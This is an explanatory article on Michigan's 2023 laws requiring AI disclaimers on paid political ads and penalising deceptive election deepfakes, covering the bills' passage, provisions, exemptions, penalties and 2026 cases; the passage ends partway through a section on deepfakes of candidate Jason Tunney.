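# Penelope Tsernoglou's 2023 Michigan law requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political ads

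## How the law was written and passed

On 30 November 2023 Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan signed four bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in election campaigns. State Representative Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat from East Lansing who chaired the House Elections Committee, sponsored the two that contain the main rules. House Bill 5141 requires a disclaimer on paid political ads with images, audio or video generated wholly or substantially by AI. House Bill 5144 makes it a crime to distribute certain deceptive AI media in the 90 days before an election unless the media carry a different disclaimer. House Bill 5143 defines AI, and House Bill 5145 adds a sentencing guideline. All four took effect on 13 February 2024.

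A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, sound or video on request, can make one in seconds. House Bill 5144 covers only deepfakes, while House Bill 5141 also requires a label on other AI images in paid political ads, such as a picture of an imaginary street.

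The two rules belong to different statutes. The Michigan Campaign Finance Act of 1976 governs political contributions and spending, the reports campaigns must file, and campaign advertising (MichiganVotes). It already required printed matter and broadcast ads to name whoever paid for them, and House Bill 5141 added the AI label requirement as section 59. The Michigan Election Law of 1954 covers how elections are run, including nominations, primaries, the duties of election officials and election offences (Michigan House of Representatives, 2023). House Bill 5144 added section 932f to that law.

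### What worried legislators in 2023

Campaigns began experimenting with generative AI months before the bills were introduced. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad made entirely of AI images, showing boarded-up storefronts and armoured patrols in the streets after an imagined re-election of President Joe Biden. Small print disclosed the use of AI. In July Never Back Down, a political action committee supporting Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, cloned Donald Trump's voice so that he seemed to read aloud a social media post he had only written. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday in late November described both cases. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Campaigns; Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described another, in which DeSantis's own campaign had allegedly used AI images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former federal health official, without disclosing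 it.

Federal rules were slow in coming. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates federal campaign finance, to apply its existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" to AI deepfakes. The FEC took a first procedural step in August and invited public comment, but had not ruled by the time Michigan acted. In Congress, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley were sponsoring a bill to ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. Jocelyn Benson, Michigan's Secretary of State, travelled to Washington in early November to support the bill and asked for federal money so that states could hire someone to deal with AI.

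The House Fiscal Agency's *Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence for Political Campaigns* (2023), a nonpartisan staff analysis of the Michigan bills, listed four states that had already regulated political deepfakes. In 2019, Texas banned deceptive deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, and California regulated them in the 60 days before one. In 2023, Minnesota adopted a 90-day window, the length Michigan chose, and Washington State adopted a disclosure rule. The agency treated California's law as expired since January 2023, but Public Citizen's *Michigan Becomes Fifth State to Regulate A.I. in Elections* still counted it.

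### The sponsors and their reasons

Tsernoglou and three colleagues introduced five bills on 12 October 2023. Tsernoglou sponsored House Bills 5141 and 5144. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican from Vassar, sponsored House Bill 5143, which defines artificial intelligence for the Campaign Finance Act. The other two were companion bills that added the new felonies in Tsernoglou's bills to the state's sentencing guidelines. Ranjeev Puri, a Democrat from Canton, sponsored House Bill 5142, the companion to House Bill 5141, and Noah Arbit, a Democrat from West Bloomfield, sponsored House Bill 5145, the companion to House Bill 5144.

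Clauses called tie-bars linked the bills, stopping one from taking effect unless another also became law. House Bills 5141 and 5143 each depended on the other, because the labelling rule needed the definition and the definition had no other use. The sentencing bills depended on the bills that created the felonies, but no bill depended on the sentencing bills.

In the sponsors' announcement (Michigan House Democrats, 2023), Tsernoglou said the matter was urgent because of the coming presidential election, and that labels were needed "so that voters are not misled by fake or digitally altered content." Bierlein stressed transparency. Arbit spoke of malicious actors spreading disinformation and wanted Michigan to lead the country, and Puri called disclaimers long overdue.

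Before a Senate committee on 8 November, Tsernoglou argued again that the bills had to be in force for the 2024 election, because voters would find computer fabrications extremely hard, if not impossible, to spot, according to The Livingston Post's *AI use disclaimers for election ads passes in Senate*. By the time the bills were signed, she had added a broader reason, citing "a lot of mistrust in government these days" in a release from the Michigan House Democrats (2023) and describing a duty to show that the state opposed deceiving voters.

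### The October hearing

The House Elections Committee heard the bills on 17 October, five days after their introduction. Tsernoglou, Bierlein and Arbit played examples of deepfakes, including a recording of Biden congratulating Tsernoglou on the legislation, which she said had taken three minutes to generate. Voters Not Politicians, a nonpartisan election reform group, had prepared a parody ad in which former Michigan governors contradicted their own views and cheered for Ohio State's football team, according to States Newsroom's *Lawmakers push forward on package addressing deepfakes in political ads* (2023).

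Voters Not Politicians, Public Citizen and the Michigan Department of State, which Benson headed, all testified in favour of the bills. Erin Schor, the department's legislative policy director, presented them as an extension of existing practice, since Michigan already gave voters a 100-word summary of each ballot question and required advertisers to say who had paid for their ads. Supporters also argued that disclosure would inform voters without restricting free speech.

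Sheri Ritchie registered opposition to the bills for four groups, Michigan Fair Elections, Pure Integrity Michigan Elections, Stand Up Michigan and the Freedom Alliance Project, but did not speak. The House Fiscal Agency recorded no argument against the bills in committee testimony, though it did record concerns about which penalties and remedies were appropriate and how to make sure the legislation applied only to bad actors. Those concerns were reasonable for a bill that, as introduced, allowed jail time for a first missing label.

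Six members then voted to send House Bill 5141 to the full House, and none voted against it. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023) shows that all six were Democrats. The two Republicans, Rachelle Smit and Jay DeBoyer, passed instead of voting.

### How bipartisan was it?

The sponsors called the package bipartisan when they introduced it and again after the signing, and Public Citizen also did, but House Bill 5141 drew few Republican votes in the House. It passed 59 to 51 on 1 November, when Democrats held 56 of the 110 seats. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2023) lists three Republicans among the 59: Brian BeGole, Bierlein and Bill Schuette. Joseph Aragona, a Republican co-sponsor, voted no and had his name removed from the bill.

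Republican support differed from bill to bill. Seven Republicans voted for Bierlein's definition bill, which passed 63 to 47. Four voted for House Bill 5144, the deepfake rule, which passed 60 to 50, and only two voted for Arbit's sentencing bill. DeBoyer amended House Bill 5144 on the floor and then voted against it.

On 9 November the Senate passed the four surviving bills 20 to 16 on party lines. The amended House Bill 5141 returned to the House the same day, where members waived the usual one-day wait and accepted the Senate's version 60 to 46, with four not voting, according to LegiScan's *MI HB5141* (2023). Since there were only 56 Democrats, at least four Republicans must have voted yes. The sponsorship can fairly be called bipartisan, because a Republican sponsored one of the four enacted bills, but the word overstates Republican support in the votes.

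### What changed between the House and the Senate

House Bill 5141 went through three main versions. The first, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5141* (2023), dated 12 October, covered ads generated "in whole or in part" by AI. On 31 October the House replaced "in part" with "substantially", so the bill no longer covered ads with only a minor AI element. The next day the House adopted an amendment from Bierlein that removed the court for Ingham County, which contains the state capital, from the list of courts that could hear cases under the bill.

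The Senate made much larger changes. The table compares the Michigan Legislature's *Substitute for House Bill No. 5141* (2023), which the House passed on 1 November, with the Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 5141* (2023), which became law.

| | House version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for an unlabelled ad | Up to 93 days in jail for a first or second violation; a felony with up to two years in prison for a third | Civil fines only |
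| Court orders | The attorney general or an injured candidate could ask a court to stop a violation | No such provision |
| AI images, audio or video about an election that are not ads | A separate disclaimer, with possible jail for committees and repeat offenders | No disclaimer |
| Whose ads | Ads by or on behalf of a candidate or committee | Ads by anyone, unless exempt |
| Payment | Any advertisement | Paid advertisements only |
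| Regulated businesses | No special exemption | Exempt if regulated by the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission |

Both versions also require a disclaimer on AI-generated prerecorded calls that urge a vote for or against a candidate or ballot question. That requirement is in an older section of the Campaign Finance Act, not in section 59.

The switch to civil fines fits the concern about penalties raised at the October hearing. The removal of court orders may matter more, because a court order can take an ad off the air before the vote, while a fine comes after the ad has run. House Bill 5144, which covers deliberate deception, kept its criminal penalties and the option of going to court, so the Senate was lenient only about missing labels.

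The Senate broadened the label requirement by striking the words "by or on behalf of a candidate or committee", which extended it to paid ads from companies, advocacy groups and private individuals. It also added "issue advertisements" to the list of examples. The limit to paid ads, however, narrowed the requirement. Under section 59, a supporter who makes an AI video about a candidate and posts it for free does not have to label it, although the House version would have required a label.

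Senator Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat from Royal Oak, proposed the exemption for businesses regulated by the state utilities commission or the federal broadcasting and telecommunications commission. The exemption also covers those businesses' affiliates.

According to MichiganVotes' *2023 House Bill 5144 / Public Act 265* (2023), the Senate also limited House Bill 5144 to media produced by AI, while the House version had covered fakes made by any technical means. The Senate Fiscal Agency's *Materially Deceptive Media* (2023) had illustrated the problem with a doctored photograph from 2020, tweeted by Representative Paul Gosar of Arizona, that showed Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president. Yet an equally misleading picture edited by hand would fall outside the enacted rule.

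Press coverage continued to describe penalties that the Senate had deleted. The Livingston Post, reporting the Senate vote, described a 93-day misdemeanour for a first missing label and a felony for a third. The Associated Press repeated the 93-day jail term later in November.

### Why only four of the five bills became law

Puri's House Bill 5142 passed the House on 1 November by 59 to 51, the same vote as House Bill 5141. It would have listed a third unlabelled ad in the sentencing guidelines as a Class G felony, with a maximum of two years in prison. The bill reached the Senate Elections and Ethics Committee on 2 November and stayed there, according to LegiScan's *MI HB5142* (2023). After the Senate removed the felony from House Bill 5141, the guideline had no crime to cover. No other bill depended on House Bill 5142, so the Senate could drop it without affecting the rest. Arbit's House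 Bill 5145 survived because House Bill 5144 kept its felony for repeat offenders.

### Signing and effective date

The four bills were among 23 election bills Whitmer signed that day. In *Governor Whitmer Signs Historic Election Bills Package* (Office of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, 2023), she spoke of "banning deepfakes and AI in campaign advertisements". This overstates what she had signed, because campaigns may still use AI in ads if they label it, and section 932f allows even deepfakes with the right disclaimer.

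The bills did not take effect immediately. A Michigan law normally has to wait until 90 days after the legislature ends its yearly session, unless two-thirds of the members in both chambers vote for "immediate effect" (Bridge Michigan, 2023). The House approved immediate effect for House Bill 5141 by voice vote, moments after only 59 of its 110 members had voted for the bill itself. The Senate, where Democrats held 20 of the 38 seats, did not approve immediate effect, which required 26 votes.

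The date therefore depended on when the session ended. In 2023 the legislature adjourned for the year on 14 November, before Thanksgiving for the first time in more than 50 years, according to CBS News' *Michigan Legislature adjourns before Thanksgiving*. The main reason was that Democrats had passed a law moving the presidential primary to 27 February 2024, also without immediate effect, and adjourning in December as usual would have brought it into force too late. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *This Week in Government* (2023) added that two Democrats were about to leave the House to become mayors, which would cost the party its majority. The 90 days ran out on 12 February, and the AI rules took effect the next day, two weeks before the primary.

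## Which ads need a label, what it must say, and who is exempt

Since 13 February 2024, anyone who creates, originally publishes or originally distributes a "qualified political advertisement" has had to put an AI disclaimer on it. Section 59, in the Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5141* (2023), defines such an ad by four tests:

- It is a paid advertisement.
- It relates to a candidate for federal, state or local office in Michigan, an election to such an office, or a ballot question.
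- It contains an image, audio or video.
- AI generated that image, audio or video "in whole or substantially".

An ad that fails any of these tests needs no label under section 59.

### How wide the tests are

The bill lists several kinds of paid advertisement, including search engine marketing, video ads, issue ads, sponsorships, ads in mobile apps and messaging services, and native ads, which imitate the articles or posts around them. The list omits television, radio and newspaper ads, but the phrase "any paid advertisement" covers them too. Otherwise, the exemptions for stations and newspapers would have no purpose.

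An AI-generated ad can need a label if it relates to a candidate, an election or a ballot question, even if it doesn't urge anyone to vote. The Campaign Finance Act treats elected officials as candidates for re-election unless the law bars them from running again or they miss the filing deadline. MichiganVotes' *2026 Initiative Petition 1* (2026) reproduces this definition. An AI-generated attack on a sitting state representative may therefore need a label more than a year before the next election. Ads for a petition drive can also need one, because a proposal counts as a ballot question "whether or not it qualifies for the ballot".

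Section 59 has no time limit, unlike section 932f, which applies only in the 90 days before an election. Section 59's text covers candidates for Congress and the presidency, but the Department of State has not been applying it to federal candidates.

The law can require a label even on an ad that could not fool anyone. According to Elias Law Group's *Michigan Introduces Disclaimer Requirements on Political Ads Using AI*, Michigan was the first state to regulate AI in political ads this broadly.

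### What counts as artificial intelligence

The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 5143* (2023) defines AI for the whole Campaign Finance Act. AI is a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system must also use machine and human inputs to do all of the following:

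- perceive real and virtual environments;
- turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis;
- use the models to formulate "options for information or action".

Congress had used nearly the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, now part of the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2022). The federal version lists the three functions in a separate sentence describing what AI systems do. Michigan joined the two sentences and added "all of the following", so a system that lacks any one of the three functions clearly falls outside its definition. The opening words also match an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development definition reproduced in Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*.

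None of these definitions mentions generating pictures, sound or text. They fit a self-driving car, which observes a road and decides when to brake, more naturally than an image generator. An image generator can still meet Michigan's definition if its training pictures count as perceptions, its trained network as a model and its output as an option for information. A court would probably reject a campaign's argument that its software does not "perceive" anything, because section 59 would then not cover the tools that prompted it.

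The definition may also be too broad in places. Photo software that finds a face and sharpens it could qualify as AI, and then only the word "substantially" would keep ordinary retouching outside the rule.

### What the disclaimer must convey

The disclaimer must state, clearly and conspicuously, that the ad was generated in whole or substantially by AI. Section 59 does not prescribe exact wording. Bridge Michigan described a June 2026 ad for Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor. In it, an AI-generated version of Attorney General Dana Nessel told viewers that "this video was generated completely by artificial intelligence", then added the manipulation disclaimer from section 932f.

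The format depends on the medium, and the disclaimer must always be in the same language as the ad.

| Type of ad | Written disclaimer | Spoken disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic | Letters at least as large as most of the text in the ad | Not required |
| Audio | Not required | At least 3 seconds, clearly audible and intelligible, at the beginning or end |
| Video with sound | On screen for at least 4 seconds, in letters at least as large as most of the other text | At least 3 seconds, clearly audible and intelligible, at the beginning or end |

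If a video with sound has no other text, the written disclaimer must be large enough for the average viewer to read easily. Graphics have no equivalent rule, so the label on an AI picture without words has no minimum letter size, though it must still be clear and conspicuous. The disclaimer does not have to match the largest text. For example, on a leaflet with a huge headline and several paragraphs of small print, letters the size of the small print would meet the size rule.

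The required disclaimer can exaggerate how much of an ad is artificial. One AI-generated image is enough to bring an ad under section 59, but the disclaimer must then describe the ad as wholly or substantially AI-generated. If an ad adds one AI picture to a minute of real footage, "this ad contains an AI-generated image" would be more accurate, but that wording may not comply because it does not convey what section 59 requires.

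### A worked example

Suppose a political committee pays a streaming service to run a 30-second video ad supporting a candidate for the Michigan House. Most of the footage is real, but AI generated the narrator's voice and a five-second scene of a cheering crowd.

The ad needs a label because it is paid, relates to a candidate for state office, and contains audio and video generated entirely by AI. Either the voice or the crowd scene would be enough to require one. The other 25 seconds of footage are real, but the ad still needs a label because the test applies to any image, audio or video within it.

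The committee could comply with the sentence "This ad was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." The ad must show the sentence for at least four seconds, in letters as large as most of the other text. A speaker must also read it at the beginning or end for at least three seconds, and reading it at an ordinary pace takes about four. The AI narrator can do this while the text is on screen. If the committee also runs the ad in Spanish, that version needs a written and spoken disclaimer in Spanish.

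Section 932f would not apply to this ad because neither the voice nor the crowd imitates a real person. If the committee had cloned the opposing candidate's voice, it would also have to check that section.

### Prerecorded calls

Section 47 of the Campaign Finance Act requires AI-generated prerecorded phone messages to include the sentence "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence" and the name and contact details of whoever paid for them. It sets no minimum length for the AI sentence and leaves placement to rules issued by the Secretary of State. A general rule in the Michigan Administrative Code requires campaign media to include such disclaimers "clearly and unequivocally". Knowingly violating section 47 is a misdemeanour, whereas violating section 59 leads only to civil fines.

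The requirement covers fewer messages than section 59. It applies only to calls that expressly ask people to support or oppose a specific candidate or ballot question, or the effort to put a question on the ballot. The Michigan Bureau of Elections' manual for political committees, *Michigan Campaign Finance*, gives "vote for", "elect", "defeat" and "reject" as examples of express language. A call in which an AI voice praises a candidate's record without urging a vote would not need the prescribed sentence.

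A prerecorded call might still need a label under section 59, since a paid audio message about a candidate appears to pass all four tests. However, another subsection of section 59 refers to "a qualified political advertisement or prerecorded telephone message", which suggests that legislators considered the two separate. AI systems that hold live conversations with voters raise a further problem because their words are not prerecorded.

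The rule for calls was section 47(7) until 3 December 2026, when Proposal 2 moved it to section 47(8) without changing the sentence on AI. Proposal 2, a campaign finance measure, passed in November with 81% of the vote, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Deputy Secretary Edevbie statement on temporary restraining order issued against Proposal 2* (2026). LaPlante (2026) reported in *Federal judge issues temporary halt to Prop 2 enforcement* that a federal judge has temporarily barred the state from enforcing parts of the measure against the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank that is challenging the measure in court.

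Proposal 2 may also have extended the AI sentence to more calls. The text on MichiganVotes includes a new clause that applies section 47's requirements to "electioneering communications". These include mass phone calls that refer to a candidate and target that candidate's voters within 100 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, even if they do not urge a vote. But the subsection on prerecorded calls still refers only to express appeals, so it is unclear which wording prevails. Proposal 2 did not amend section 59 or the definition of AI.

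### Borderline cases

**AI-written text.** An ad made only of words needs no label, even if AI wrote all of them, because section 59 covers only images, audio and video. A human actor can also read an AI-written script without a disclaimer. The law therefore leaves out a common use of AI. John Sellek, who runs a public affairs firm in Lansing, told Bridge Michigan in 2026 that fully faked ads were still fairly rare but that AI was increasingly "creeping into the generation of text, graphics".

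A supporter's unpaid post needs no label, but it probably becomes a paid advertisement if a campaign pays the platform to show it to more people.

Section 59 does not specify whether "paid" refers to production or placement, so it is unclear whether the law covers a video that a campaign pays a studio to make but posts on its own account for free. The Michigan Bureau of Elections states in its manual that free social media posts and emails are not paid political advertisements under section 47, which suggests that "paid" refers to placement. However, that advice concerns notices of who paid for an ad, and the manual's chapter on those notices does not discuss AI.

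The four-second and three-second rules apply only to video that "also includes audio". A silent AI video still needs a clear and conspicuous disclaimer, but section 59 does not specify how long it must stay on screen. The letter-size rule for graphics applies if a silent video counts as a "graphic communication", a term the section does not define.

Using AI to brighten a real photograph of a candidate or remove a speck of dust from it probably does not require a label. The word "substantially" seems to exclude such minor edits, but neither House Bill 5141 nor House Bill 5143 defines the word, and the Department of State does not appear to have published guidance.

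Small edits that change a picture's meaning are hard to classify. If a campaign uses AI to add handcuffs to a real photograph of an opponent, most of the image is still genuine, but the ad's message depends on the handcuffs. A test based on how much of the image AI produced might exclude the ad, while a test based on its effect on viewers would include it. The second test fits the law's purpose better, but the word "generated" gives some support to the first.

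Editing without AI does not trigger the label requirement, however misleading the result. In one disputed ad from 2026, footage of Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for Congress, appeared on a folder on President Trump's desk. Bridge Michigan reported that Michigan Values PAC, the group behind the ad, denied using AI. If ordinary editing software produced the effect, section 59 did not require a label.

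### News coverage and paid broadcasts

Section 59 places the labelling duty mainly on political advertisers. *Michigan Becomes the Fifth State to Require Disclosure*, which the Nevada Broadcasters Association reprinted from the Broadcast Law Blog, explained this to media companies soon after the signing.

Radio and television stations, including cable and satellite operators, may air an unlabelled AI ad in a genuine newscast, news interview, news documentary or live report if the broadcast makes clear that the ad does not accurately represent the speech or conduct of the person in it. A presenter can explain this, or the station can put a notice on screen. This condition suits a fake speech, but it is hard to apply to an imaginary crowd, which does not represent any particular person.

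A station paid to broadcast a political ad is also exempt, without conditions. It does not have to warn the advertiser about the rule or check whether AI made the ad.

### Websites and periodicals

Websites, newspapers and magazines need a clearly stated written policy that AI-generated political ads must carry the disclaimer, and they must give that policy to anyone who creates, distributes or seeks to publish such ads. A separate subsection protects a platform from liability if the platform can show it gave notice that it bans unlabelled AI ads. A newspaper could meet both conditions by sending its policy to every political advertiser and keeping a record.

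The exemption describes a platform that "routinely carries news and commentary of general interest". That clearly fits a newspaper's website, but it is less clear whether it fits a search engine, a music service or a social network whose users post on all kinds of subjects. The Nevada Broadcasters Association reprint called the wording for online providers "not entirely clear", but concluded that those with a suitable policy appeared to be exempt.

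### Satire and parody

An ad that "constitutes satire or parody" needs no AI disclaimer. Section 59 does not define either word or require the joke to be obvious. According to the Nevada Broadcasters Association reprint, advertisers might try to describe many political ads as satire, which would stretch the law's apparent intent. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Bridge Michigan that satire and parody are protected "no matter what", and that the First Amendment leaves only limited ways to regulate political speech.

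The exemption for satire might have covered the fully AI-generated ads that Nesbitt's campaign released in June 2026. One showed Nesbitt driving a tractor through a seven-layer cake at what seemed to be a fundraiser for Jocelyn Benson, a Democratic candidate for governor. The campaign included the disclaimers anyway, possibly because adding a few seconds of text and speech was easier than arguing about whether the ad was satire.

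### Utilities and communications companies

The broadest exemption covers any business regulated by the Michigan Public Service Commission or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), along with its affiliates. For example, an electric utility could pay for an AI-generated video against a ballot question without labelling it, and would not need a written policy, a news purpose or a claim of satire to qualify.

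The Campaign Finance Act's definition of "business" includes nonprofit organisations, as the Michigan Legislature restated in House Bill 5143. A nonprofit advocacy group linked to a utility might therefore qualify as an exempt affiliate. It is unclear how close the link must be, because neither section 59 nor the Act's main list of definitions explains "affiliate". Proposal 2 counts a group as affiliated if a utility directly or indirectly establishes, finances, maintains or controls it, but that test applies only to a new ban on certain political contributions by utilities.

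The exemption also conflicts with the rule for news broadcasts. The FCC regulates radio and television stations, so a literal reading would exempt them even if they showed a deepfake on the news without saying it was false. The condition on news coverage would then have little effect. A court might read the business exemption more narrowly to avoid that result, but the exemption's text contains no such limit.

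### Who remains responsible

An exemption for a station or website does not excuse the advertiser. If a committee buys airtime for an unlabelled AI ad, the station is exempt, but the committee is still responsible as the ad's original distributor. An agency that made the ad may be responsible too, because section 59 also applies to anyone who "creates" one. The satire exemption, by contrast, removes the ad itself from the rule, so it protects everyone involved.

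Section 59 does not require proof that an advertiser knew an ad used AI. A campaign could break the rule by running a video without realising that its agency had generated some of the scenes with AI. Elias Law Group recommended that political groups require vendors to disclose any use of AI and consider covering this in their contracts.

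## The separate rule for deepfakes near an election

A campaign can leave off an AI label by mistake, but section 932f of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* applies only to people who knowingly use deepfakes to mislead voters. To convict someone, a prosecutor must prove every element of the offence.

### The elements of the offence

The rule covers "materially deceptive media", meaning AI-produced deepfakes that a reasonable viewer or listener would believe. The person depicted does not have to be a candidate, so a fake recording of a retired governor denouncing a candidate could qualify. Section 932f has no exemption for satire, but most satire, such as an obvious cartoon, falls outside the rule because a reasonable person would not believe it was real.

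The rule's restriction to AI has critics. In an interview for *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026), Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, argued that if deception is the concern, it should not matter whether a fake comes from AI, Photoshop or an actor.

The enacted rule applies only to a distributor who knows that the media falsely represents the person, which protects a voter who shares a deepfake believing it is real. The version Tsernoglou introduced, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5144*, also covered anyone who "recklessly disregards" whether the media is a false representation. Under that wording, a campaign manager who ran a suspicious clip without asking where it came from could have committed the crime.

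The rule applies only to deepfakes distributed within 90 days before an election, including primaries and local elections. In 2026, the window for the 4 August primary opened on 6 May and the window for the 3 November general election opened on 5 August, so together they covered almost six months. It is unclear whether someone who posts a deepfake 91 days before an election and leaves it online is still distributing it once the window opens.

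The rule applies only if the distributor intends to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, so it doesn't cover a deepfake about a ballot question unless the distributor also means to hurt a candidate. It is less clear whether the rule covers deepfakes that flatter a candidate. A campaign that fabricates a video of its own candidate rescuing a child wants to help that candidate, but a prosecutor could argue that it also wants to damage the rival's chances.

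The distributor must also intend to change how people vote by making them believe that the fake speech or conduct was real. A television station that shows a deepfake to expose it has no such intent, so section 932f does not need the detailed news exemptions in section 59.

Finally, the harm to the candidate and the effect on voting must both be reasonably likely. A prosecutor does not have to show that anyone changed their vote, but a clip that only a dozen people saw might not meet this standard.

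The rule applies to free social media posts as well as paid ads, as Elias Law Group pointed out. It also covers agreements to have someone else distribute a deepfake. Making one and keeping it private is legal.

### The manipulation disclaimer

A distributor who adds a proper manipulation disclaimer commits no offence, even if every other element of the offence is present. Section 932f provides a model sentence, which states that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated by technical means" and "depicts speech or ...". Other wording is acceptable if it conveys both facts.

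In a video, the disclaimer must stay on screen from start to finish. In audio-only media, a speaker must read the disclaimer clearly at the beginning and the end. The rules on letter size and language are much the same as in section 59.

Anyone who makes a deepfake by editing an existing image, recording or video must also cite the source of the unedited original. This lets voters check what really happened, which the AI disclaimer does not. The requirement may not cover cloned voices, because software that learns a voice from old recordings and then produces new speech is not obviously "editing" any of them.

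| | AI disclaimer (section 59) | Manipulation disclaimer (section 932f) |
|---|---|---|
| Period | All year | 90 days before an election |
| Material | Paid political ads with wholly or substantially AI-generated images, audio or video | Believable AI fakes of a person, paid or free |
| Intent to deceive | Irrelevant | Necessary for an offence |
| Knowledge | Not required | Distributor must know the media is false |
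| Message | AI generated the ad, wholly or substantially | The media is manipulated and the events did not occur |
| Video with sound | On screen for at least 4 seconds and spoken for at least 3 | On screen throughout, with no spoken version |
| Audio only | At the beginning or end | At the beginning and end |
| Citation of the original | Never | If the deepfake is an edited version of existing media |
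| Consequence of a breach | Civil fine | Criminal penalties and a possible court order |

A paid attack ad that clones an opponent's voice in October may need both the AI disclaimer and the deepfake disclaimer. Viewers cannot tell from the AI disclaimer that the opponent never said the words, and the model sentence for the deepfake disclaimer in section 932f does not mention AI.

The two rules may also differ in races for Congress and the presidency. Sam May, the Department of State's press secretary, told Bridge Michigan that the department does not apply section 59 to federal candidates because the Campaign Finance Act's definition of "candidate" excludes them. Section 932f is in a different statute and expressly includes federal elections.

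### Penalties and House Bill 5145

A first violation is a misdemeanour punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. A violation within five years of a previous conviction is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

The fines alone would do little to deter a well-funded campaign. Jason Tunney, a Republican candidate for the state Senate, for example, had raised $745,292 by 18 October 2026, according to Planet Detroit. The threat of jail matters more, but the felony charge is unlikely to stop repeated deepfakes in one campaign, because it requires an earlier conviction. Someone who releases five deepfakes in a month, before any case reaches a verdict, faces only misdemeanour charges.

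House Bill 5145 adds this felony to the sentencing guidelines, which judges use to work out a recommended minimum sentence. The guidelines do not cover misdemeanours, so the bill does not affect first offenders. The bill also added a guideline for intimidating an election official and had a second tie-bar, to House Bill 4129 (Michigan Legislature, *MI HB5145*, 2023).

### Who can ask for a court order

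The attorney general or the person the deepfake depicts can sue to stop a violation. So can a candidate it has harmed or is likely to harm, or an organisation that represents the voters it might deceive. A voters' group could therefore sue even if the candidate preferred not to draw attention to the deepfake. The case goes to the circuit court in a county where one of the parties lives or where the deepfake could influence voters.

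The judge must first check whether the complaint is frivolous. If it appears to be, the defendant does not have to respond until the plaintiff has explained why the case should continue. A plaintiff who cannot do so loses the case and may have to pay the defendant's costs and legal fees. The judge can also penalise the plaintiff's lawyer.

This check could help people who share genuine but embarrassing recordings. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Jackson that AI "creates cover" for wrongdoers to dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician could try to do the same under section 932f by suing over an authentic clip.

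A plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false. That standard is higher than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, but lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. To meet it, a plaintiff may need the defendant's messages or editing files, which take time to obtain. A successful plaintiff other than the attorney general may recover costs and legal fees, but section 932f does not provide for damages.

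### Why an order may come too late

Section 932f allows only a permanent injunction, which a court grants at the end of a case. It forbids every plaintiff, including the attorney general, from seeking a preliminary injunction, which could take a deepfake offline while the case continued. The bill already contained this restriction on preliminary injunctions when it reached the Senate, according to the Senate Fiscal Agency.

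Suppose a candidate discovered a deepfake on 13 October 2026, three weeks before the general election, and the next day had a complaint delivered to the person responsible. Michigan's court rules ordinarily give a defendant 21 days to answer a complaint received in person, so the answer would be due on 4 November, the day after the election. The two sides would not yet have argued about what the defendant knew.

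The right to a court order is almost useless to a candidate attacked in the last weeks of a campaign. A judge could speed up the case, but a full hearing before the vote would be unlikely. The candidate would have to rely on publicity, the platform's own rules, or the hope that the threat of prosecution would persuade the distributor to remove the video.

The ban probably reflects concern about the First Amendment, because a preliminary injunction would let a judge block political speech before deciding whether it was illegal. But victims of sexual deepfakes, which Michigan outlawed in 2025 according to Michigan Public's *"Deepfake" videos and images involving sexual situations are now against Michigan law* (2025), can ask for a temporary restraining order. They can also seek compensation for financial loss and mental anguish under the same law, as set out in the Michigan Legislature's *Damages;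 economic and noneconomic; restraining orders; injunctions* (2025).

### Aric Nesbitt's tractor video

On 9 June 2026, eight weeks before the primary, Nesbitt's campaign for governor posted an AI-generated video on Facebook. It showed attacks on several leading Democrats, including Whitmer and Benson, and ended with Whitmer about to be run over by a tractor (Dailey, 2026, *Nesbitt AI campaign video showing Whitmer and other top Dems getting attacked*). This was the video in which an imitation of Attorney General Dana Nessel read language from both disclaimers.

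Section 932f almost certainly did not require its disclaimer on this video. No reasonable viewer would have believed that the attacks in it had really happened, and nothing suggests that Nesbitt wanted voters to believe they had. Other conditions of the rule were met, since AI had produced the video, the campaign knew the events were invented, and the 90-day window was open. The video may also have been meant to hurt Benson's campaign. If the rule had applied, the spoken notice at the end would not have been enough, because the disclaimer has to stay on screen throughout a video.

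Critics objected to the video's violence, which the disclaimers did not address. Derrick Honeyman, a spokesperson for the Michigan Democratic Party, called the video "disgusting". Joe Spaulding, who had run a campaign for ranked-choice voting, noted that only days earlier federal prosecutors had charged a man with threatening to kill Whitmer. Nesbitt replied that "the only thing getting run over here is the Whitmer legacy."

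### The Jason Tunney videos

Section 932f fits the deepfakes of Tunney much better. In December 2025 Tunney, a lawyer from Saginaw, was running in a special Republican primary for the 35th Senate District. According to Michigan News Source, videos on a website and a Facebook page falsely portrayed him as gay and as the choice of a transgender group, and had no disclaimer. The primary was on 3 February, so the 90-day window had opened on 5 November.

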